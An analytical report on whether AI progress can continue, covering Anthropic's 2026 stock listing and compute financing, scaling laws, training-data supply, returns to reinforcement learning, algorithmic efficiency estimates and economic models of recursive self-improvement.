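Short trends are unreliable in both directions. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue growth might have slowed from 10x to 7x a year, but its revenue run rate then more than tripled in one quarter. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few customers, with the five largest bringing in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

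Revenue growth has not yet produced steady profits. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All six supply chips or computing services, so part of this money may return to them as orders.

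Anthropic's shares closed just above $97 on their first day of trading, 17% over the $83 offer price, even though American share indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were evidently still willing to pay for AI growth three weeks after Alphabet's fall. At the offer price, though, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' share rights, less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October.

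Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, far more than it raised, on purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. But it has about $237 billion to draw on, made up of $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and the money from the two share sales.

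### How a loss of confidence would reach the labs

Investors could not vote for a different strategy at Anthropic, because its seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised on the day of the listing not to bend to business pressure. Anthropic announced the delay to its next pre-training run 11 days later. Shareholders would influence the company mainly through its share price, because if the shares fell, Anthropic would have to give up more of the company to raise the same sum.

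Much of the labs' hardware depends on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes some of the arrangements. For one set of Google-designed chips, a company created for the purpose can borrow up to $34.5 billion, buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest protected part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google partly guarantees their rent.

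Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. This is good evidence that lenders are willing to lend during a boom, but the guarantees on those loans come from companies that depend on the same boom. If investors lost faith in AI as a whole, Broadcom would lose orders just as lenders called on its guarantee, and Google already spends more cash than it generates.

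A loss of confidence would probably first make new loans more expensive or unavailable. Compute would keep growing for a while, since lenders release the money for the Broadcom deal in about 16 stages over more than a year and data centres already under construction would still open. Growth would slow once those commitments ran out. The labs would then have to choose between serving paying customers and running the experiments and training runs that produce better models.

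OpenAI looks more exposed to a slowdown than Anthropic. In late 2025, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028 and had about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. These figures are a year old, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares in April to its heavy spending on computing.

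If an AI lab went bankrupt, the chips it used would still exist. If Anthropic defaulted, for example, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and a rival might end up using it. A financial crash could therefore reduce the number of competitors well before it reduced the world's stock of compute.

### What slower growth in compute does to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, C × A. New methods come from experiments, and their rate of arrival follows an equation from the economics of research:

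dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments. Because β is positive, each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to get than the last. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing, and efficiency's growth rate then settles at λ/β times E's growth rate.

The model also assumes that training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's research compute. The result is a simple proportion:

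growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. The paper estimates γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by about 37%. It uses a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, compute growth of 4x a year doubles the horizon about every seven months, which matches the actual trend from 2019 to 2025. Growth of 2.3x a year, the forecast worldwide rate, would double it about every 11 months.

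To test the model, the researchers compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two model families decisive.

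One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In that forecast, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. When the researchers allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

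All of these delays depend on the assumption that compute for experiments limits the development of new methods. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, as halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%. The result would change much more if methods improved at the same pace regardless of compute. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate held, halving compute growth from 4x to 2x a year would leave the horizon growing at about 74% of its old rate, instead of 50%. Freezing compute would leave it growing at 48% of its old rate, whereas in the paper's model its growth would fall towards zero. The 3.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot improve algorithms rapidly without more chips.

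Progress since 2024 fits the model less well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated about four months. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which in this model should give a doubling time of about seven months. Some other input, such as reinforcement learning or help from AI systems themselves, may have sped up progress, or the measure may be flawed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful the horizon is as a measure of capability.

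METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as in the faster trend, it would reach a month of work, about 170 hours, during 2027. A slowdown in compute around 2029 would come too late to delay that, though it could still delay AI that handles projects lasting a year or more.

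## Do larger training runs still pay, and is there enough data for them?

Forecasts of how slower spending would affect AI progress assume that a company gains about the same amount of capability each time it multiplies its compute by a given factor. This assumption comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They describe how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows, and labs use them to predict how good a large model will be before paying to train it.

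"Error" here means the model's loss in pre-training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. (OpenAI has proposed perplexity, the same quantity on another scale, as a measure of capability.)

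Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their loss followed a power law in compute, C:

loss ∝ C<sup>−0.05</sup>

They advised developers with more compute to enlarge the model faster than the dataset. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that the two should grow at the same pace, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. The rule of 20 tokens per weight comes from their work. A training run takes about six operations per weight per token, so a developer who follows the rule and quadruples its compute needs twice as many tokens, which makes data a possible bottleneck.

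### A million times the compute

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculates in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that if loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>). In OpenAI's own graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a million-fold. Ord's paradox is that AI has improved very fast per year but very slowly per unit of compute.

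If compute grows 4x a year, the million-fold increase needed for a halving takes ten years. If better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows 12x a year and the halving takes about five and a half years. But Ord argues that such methods don't change the exponent, so the next halving needs another million-fold increase. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview podcast, that the labs have managed one halving, and that by the third "probably it's game over".

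Some of this difficulty comes from counting error that no model could remove. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so newer laws include a floor. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model that the company trained from scratch, uses the form

loss = A × C<sup>−α</sup> + E

where E is the loss that remains however much compute a developer spends, and the researchers find A and α by training a series of smaller models. In Hoffmann's results, according to Epoch AI, the part above the floor shrinks roughly with the cube root of model size. Halving that part takes eight times as many weights and eight times as many tokens, so 64 times the compute. This is close to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Ord puts at about 70-fold, and it takes three years at 4x a year.

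The total loss is still as hard to reduce as Ord says, and harder near its minimum. But halving the error takes either a million times or 64 times as much compute, depending on which error is measured, so neither number is enough to determine how much better the models will get.

### What a lower error is worth

Ord does not conclude that larger training runs will stop being worth the money. Under Kaplan's scaling law, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 19%, yet GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 better than GPT-3. Going from GPT-4 to a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would lower the loss by another 37%, about as much as those two steps together. Ord also points out that revenue may rise much faster than any technical measure of quality, so a very expensive improvement could still be a good investment.

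Small changes in error can matter a lot because the loss is a logarithm. When it falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability of the right token rises twentyfold, from about 0.25% to 5%. Small changes also compound over long tasks. An agent that must get 100 steps right in a row finishes 13% of its tasks if it fails at 2% of steps, 37% if it fails at 1%, and 61% if it fails at 0.5%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but the example shows how a slow fall in error could produce a quick rise in finished work.

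If loss had nothing to do with usefulness, this reply to the paradox could excuse any disappointing model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models with different pre-training losses after each had gone through reinforcement learning (RL). Models with lower loss consistently performed better. Loss predicted performance less closely before RL, and the relation became more regular as the amount of RL grew. A developer that skimped on pre-training would therefore end up with a weaker model after RL, even if its base model had looked much like one with more pre-training.

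The study does not estimate the improvement's monetary value. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also finds that loss tracks practical capability reasonably well, but adds that models have fallen short of expectations in many real uses.

Meanwhile, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model than before. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new methods could reach the same capability as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta also claims an advantage over the best base models available for comparison. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that pre-training can still improve.

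### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of the stock of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and later updated the figures to 2024. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Their median is somewhat higher because they ran the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs.

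| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| The web that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| The whole web, including unindexed pages | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, as an equivalent in text | 300 | not given |
| Video, as an equivalent in text | 1,350 | not given |

Estimating the usable stock of text requires two adjustments to the raw stock. Much web text is junk, and Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models worse. But a model can train on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition is equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much data, and the researchers capped this at 5 because the higher values require a very wasteful number of passes. For example, keeping a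 fifth of 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by four for repetition gives about 400 trillion.

The stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year, much more slowly than the largest training datasets, which had been growing about 2.4-fold a year and held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that pace, they would use the full stock of 400 trillion tokens during 2028, the paper's median estimate, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Finding twice as much text would delay this by only nine or ten months.

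By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a quarter of the 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP that chips and electricity might allow by 2030. The larger run would need about 800 trillion tokens, so text alone could run short before chips and electricity do.

Published models have so far used less text than the projection implies. Caputo estimated that the leading models of early 2025 were trained on around 15 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI's main pre-training run used 30 trillion, whereas the trend from 2024 would give almost 60 trillion for 2026. The comparison is weak because Microsoft is not one of the leaders, and the leaders keep their datasets secret. If 30 trillion were typical in mid-2026 and the old growth rate resumed, the available text would last until about mid-2029.

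Microsoft's run also used more text than the Hoffmann rule recommends for a model of its size. The model activates only 35 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and it trained on about 860 tokens per active weight. Microsoft AI considers 100 to 200 the efficient range for this design, but went beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run. The run took only about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the usual formula, less than a third of GPT-4's. The cost of serving customers therefore pushes companies towards small models and large datasets, and Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of text to run out slightly earlier if developers trained this way.

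Microsoft AI found that repetitive text hurts larger models more, because they learn what is new in it sooner, and further tokens then add little. The company removes exact copies, near copies, pages built from the same template, and even independently written solutions to the same programming exercise. It reports that this improved both the pre-training results and later reasoning.

Epoch AI judged that copyright would probably not reduce the total amount of training data much, since individual authors rarely sue and large publishers can sell licences, as Stack Overflow and The Atlantic have done with OpenAI. But books and reputable news are more exposed to restrictions, and they are more valuable to a developer per token than most text. In 2023, Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

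### Pictures, video and text written by models

Epoch AI counted other kinds of data and estimated a much wider range, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. That would allow training runs of 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. Data would start to limit the 4x trend in about late 2029 at the low end of the range, but not for many years at the high end.

The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI assumed that a model could represent each image or second of video as about 22 tokens, which adds around 400 trillion tokens. Training compute grows with the square of the data, so roughly tripling the data allows a run about ten times larger. For its upper estimate, Epoch AI started with two quadrillion tokens of text and four quadrillion of images and video. It assumed that this total would double by 2030, that 80% would be discarded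 as low quality, and that models would train on the rest ten times.

Epoch AI found little research on whether training a model on video makes it better at text tasks such as reasoning or programming. If it does not, the extra tokens from video would help build better video models but would not help language models keep scaling.

Synthetic data, which models generate, could in principle remove the limit. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming task, run the tests and keep the programs that pass. Epoch AI roughly estimated how much compute synthetic data would require for a company training a new model with ten times the compute of its present one. Letting the present model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer and improves its answers about as much as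 ten times the training compute would. The output should then be good enough to train the new model, and generating it takes about as much compute as the training itself. Total compute doubles, which a company could afford, though Epoch AI knew of no frontier lab that had done this in large-scale pre-training.

The main worry about training on model output is model collapse. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so each generation trained on the previous one's output may lose more of the rare material. Epoch AI regarded this danger as unresolved in 2024. Imperfect checking also lets wrong answers into the training data, and more compute does not remove them.

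There is only a little evidence that training on model-written text has actually harmed models. In November 2024, amid press reports that scaling had stopped working, The Obsolete Newsletter relayed a claim by OpenAI employees and researchers that synthetic data was making a new model resemble older ones. Microsoft AI used no model-written text in pre-training and tried to filter it out of its web data, because it believed that abilities learned by imitating other models are less robust. The company adopted this as a design principle and did not publish a trial of pre-training with such text.

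In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment. They trained two small open models on 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Google's Gemma model got worse on every subject outside maths. The other model, also a Qwen, got better at some tests of knowledge and planning and worse at much else. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely each model resembled the one that wrote the solutions. Training only on maths may have caused some of the damage, so the result is a warning about careless use of model output but does not demonstrate collapse.

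RL uses less human material than either approach. In Cheng and colleagues' RL runs, the model produced about 1.6 million attempts at 48,000 maths problems, so it wrote nearly all of the text, and only the problems and answers came from outside. But a company needs such tasks for every skill it wants a model to learn. All their RL models improved at maths, while on many other tests the Qwen and Gemma models' scores moved in opposite directions after identical training. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming but not better in general.

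### Poor returns to reinforcement learning

Models learn slowly in RL because they may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training they learn from every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pre-training does.

He measured the returns from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot the score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against compute. When the model used 100 times as much inference compute on each problem, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale the second line is half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later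 chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Earlier research suggests that 100 times more pre-training compute, the step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, so Ord estimates that matching that step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

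The early gains took little extra compute because RL started so small. If a company uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, ten times as much RL raises its total compute by only 9%. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord calculated that another million-fold increase from there would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips that trained Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the original, and using all the world's electricity for five years. In November 2025, he expected perhaps one or two more jumps of 10x or 100x before further RL scaling required large increases in total compute.

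Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had reached a similar view of the timing. RL compute was growing tenfold every few months and would soon use up the available training compute, after which it could grow only about 4x a year. But the article did not estimate returns as low as Ord's.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the compute values from its chart, so Ord had to read slopes off a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny share of the cost. Better methods can make the line steeper, and in one experiment Epoch AI gives as an example, one method's slope was more than twice another's. That experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not hold for those models.

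### Does reinforcement learning hit a ceiling?

Epoch AI's example comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on RL experiments. They described progress with an S-shaped curve:

R<sub>C</sub> − R<sub>0</sub> = (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the share of problems the model solves before RL, and R<sub>C</sub> is the share it solves after compute C. A is the ceiling on that share, C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, the model has made 91% of the gain at ten times C<sub>mid</sub> and 99% at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8% of the possible gain.

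The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, closely predicted the rest, up to 100,000, but a doubling is a short distance on a logarithmic scale. The finding that the ceiling depended on the method matters more for whether RL will stall. One change to the precision of the arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Such a ceiling limits one model and one recipe, so a lab can get past it by improving either.

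In 2026, companies reported no ceiling. Microsoft AI describes steady gains over thousands of RL steps in mathematics, science and programming, and Meta reports the same for Muse Spark, including on problems it had not trained on. In both cases the gains were log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also found this pattern.

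These results do not refute Ord, whose estimate also starts from a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The dispute is about the slope, which Meta's chart cannot settle because it measures RL compute in training steps. The straight lines also do not contradict Khatri and colleagues, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues derived both shapes from one mathematical model of RL, then checked how well curves fitted early in training predicted later scores. The reliability of these predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test, so a lab cannot rely on an early curve to predict a plateau.

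RL may only make a model rely more often on the best strategies it learned in pre-training, in which case the supply of text limits RL too. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from a Qwen model before and after RL. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier answers had used. A larger sample of earlier answers might have included some of these strategies.

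Tests with up to 1,024 attempts per problem gave mixed results. In mathematics, the trained model usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, so it had become more reliable but on a narrower range of problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. Meta reports no narrowing for Muse Spark, whose chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose along with its first-try score, though only on its training problems.

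Between August 2025 and October 2026, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose slightly faster than its trend since 2024, rather than slowing as Ord's argument might suggest. He could still be right about RL, because the index combines gains from RL with those from pre-training, better methods and longer reasoning.

### Paying for longer reasoning

If RL becomes too expensive to scale, companies can still let models reason for longer. By Ord's account, this already accounted for most of the first reasoning models' success. RL made them somewhat better at a given answer length, but it also taught them to make good use of answers about 30 times as long. But a company pays to train a model once and pays to run it with every use, and the leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them.

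Epoch AI accepts that new AI abilities are often expensive at first, but argues that their cost soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

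Companies now also train models to reason more briefly. Meta's reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises thinking time. On some tests, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again and scored higher. Meta also runs several agents in parallel, which uses more compute without making the user wait longer.

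Falling prices help followers more than leaders, because part of the saving comes from training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. A company at the frontier still has to pay the high early price for each new ability. Epoch AI warns that the fall in prices may slow, since very small models may never make good general agents. It also warns that prices have probably fallen less than benchmarks suggest, because small models trained by imitation do better on tests than in practice.

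## Could new algorithms dry up, or will AI systems keep finding them?

If chips, money or training data run short, further progress has to come from better methods, such as new model designs, cleaner data or more efficient reinforcement learning. Progress would nearly stop if compute levelled off and researchers also ran out of ideas. But it could speed up without new chips if AI systems found improvements faster than people have.

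### Do present methods have a ceiling?

Several well-known researchers think that today's language models will not reach human-level ability just by growing larger. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research lab, argues that a model trained to predict text does not learn how the physical world works and so cannot plan well in it. He favours systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that developers should combine them with programs that reason by explicit rules.

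Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, is less pessimistic. In late 2025 he described the years since 2020 as an age of scaling, in which companies mostly applied a known recipe at larger scale, and said the field was returning to an "age of research". He doubted that 100 times more compute would transform the results, because models generalise much worse than people do. Models need far more examples to learn a skill and carry less of it over to new tasks.

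Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the outside world to limit the pace of AI progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, he argued that agents that book travel or shop must learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where data arrives slowly and mistakes cost money. He had seen no sign that more compute alone would make them reliable. Cotra thought companies might get around this limit by training on games, code and simulations, if the skills transferred well enough.

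The wall that Marcus described has not appeared in test scores, which have risen faster since 2024 than before. His complaint about reliability has held up better. METR found in March 2026, according to its *Notes*, that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard programming test. LeCun's claim is harder to judge, because the strongest gains are in mathematics and programming, which need little knowledge of the physical world. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

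When METR examined Anthropic in autumn 2026, it found that the company had sped up without faster growth in training compute. This fits Sutskever's claim that research now matters more than scale. But METR measured mostly well-defined tasks, so its findings do not show that models have become better at generalising.

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine AI companies giving their own systems broad authority, including the work of team leaders, purchasing decisions and control of large sums. He said that seeing this would substantially change his mind. METR found that Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, so that condition had not been met, but it also saw signs that AI would soon do more research on its own.

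A related worry concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A standard model's weights stay fixed while customers use it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think that AI researchers might become good at raising benchmark scores without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. But they add that a system built only to raise scores could find such a breakthrough by accident, for example a method for updating a model's weights while it works.

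### How fast methods have been improving

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how capability rises with compute and attribute the gains that compute doesn't explain to better methods. Errors in the compute figures therefore lead to errors in the estimated gains from better methods, and compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main estimates, by Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues, and Whitfill and colleagues.

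| Estimated gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | Pre-training at small scale |
| 2.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | Pre-training at the scale of frontier models |
| 3x (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | Pre-training |
| 3.5x (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | All stages of development |
| 10x (Ho, 2026) | All stages of development |

Another measure is the time needed to train a model to the pre-training loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Better methods cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

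Methods that improve 2.5x a year become about 16 times as efficient over three years, while methods that improve 10x a year become 1,000 times as efficient. The estimates differ partly because the larger ones include RL and other work after pre-training, but the two that cover all stages still differ by almost a factor of three.

The difference between small and frontier scale matters for what would happen if compute stopped growing. Some improvements seem to pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

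capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, A is the level of algorithms, T is training compute, and better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T stopped growing, capability would level off at T<sup>2</sup>, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms. The real relationship is probably less strict, but the model suggests that useful new methods could become rarer because developers lack the compute to benefit from them.

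Ideas tend to become harder to find, as in the model used earlier to forecast time horizons, and industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving steadily. AI labs have also added researchers quickly, with total staff growing two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If that growth slowed, AI systems might have to do the research that new staff would have done.

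### The feedback argument

AI systems already do part of the work of finding new algorithms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, its Mythos model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

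Such help is the basis of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns parameter, usually called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient, and if r is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as efficient. In the equation for research progress used earlier to forecast time horizons, r equals λ/β.

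If AI systems did all the research and ran on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency would double the number of AI researchers the chips could run. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much work as the one before, but 2<sup>r</sup> times as many researchers do it, so it takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns parameter r | Months for each of the first four doublings of effort | Total months | Software efficiency at the end |
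|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 87 | 4x |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 | 16x |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 | 256x |

If r is below 1, growth continues but keeps slowing, and if r is exactly 1, growth is steady. If r is above 1, each step is shorter than the last, and at r = 2 the steps never add up to more than 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability would become infinite in a finite time. Real software would hit some limit first, but even a few rapid doublings could give one company a large lead.

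Estimates of r are close to the threshold of 1. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used about 0.95 in their forecast of time horizons. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both as threefold a year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. With the same growth in effort, efficiency estimates ranging from 1.5x to 10x a year would put r anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1, so the data are too poor to show whether r is above or below 1. The high end is also suspect, because the 10x estimate is recent and research effort may have grown much faster than threefold in 2026.

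### Can AI researchers make up for a lack of chips?

The calculation above treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If they can make up for running fewer experiments by designing better ones, a fixed stock of chips might not hold them back. But if every new idea needs its own large experiment, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

Economists describe this with a formula that combines research labour L and experimental compute E:

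R = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½E<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here R is research effort, and ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose AI multiplies labour L by 100 while compute E stays the same. With ρ = 0.5, the inputs are good substitutes and research effort rises about 30-fold. With ρ = −1, they are poor substitutes and effort only doubles. In the second case, more labour would barely help, because compute limits the total.

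In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labour can substitute for compute, using data on leading labs. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour could replace compute. In the other, which allowed for experiments becoming larger as frontier models grow, each was of little use without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose nine co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes these results as inconclusive.

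Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, and a cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### How strong the loop is now

The same paper tries to calculate how close AI is to "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that capabilities would grow faster and faster even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stayed constant. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

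r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the index. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

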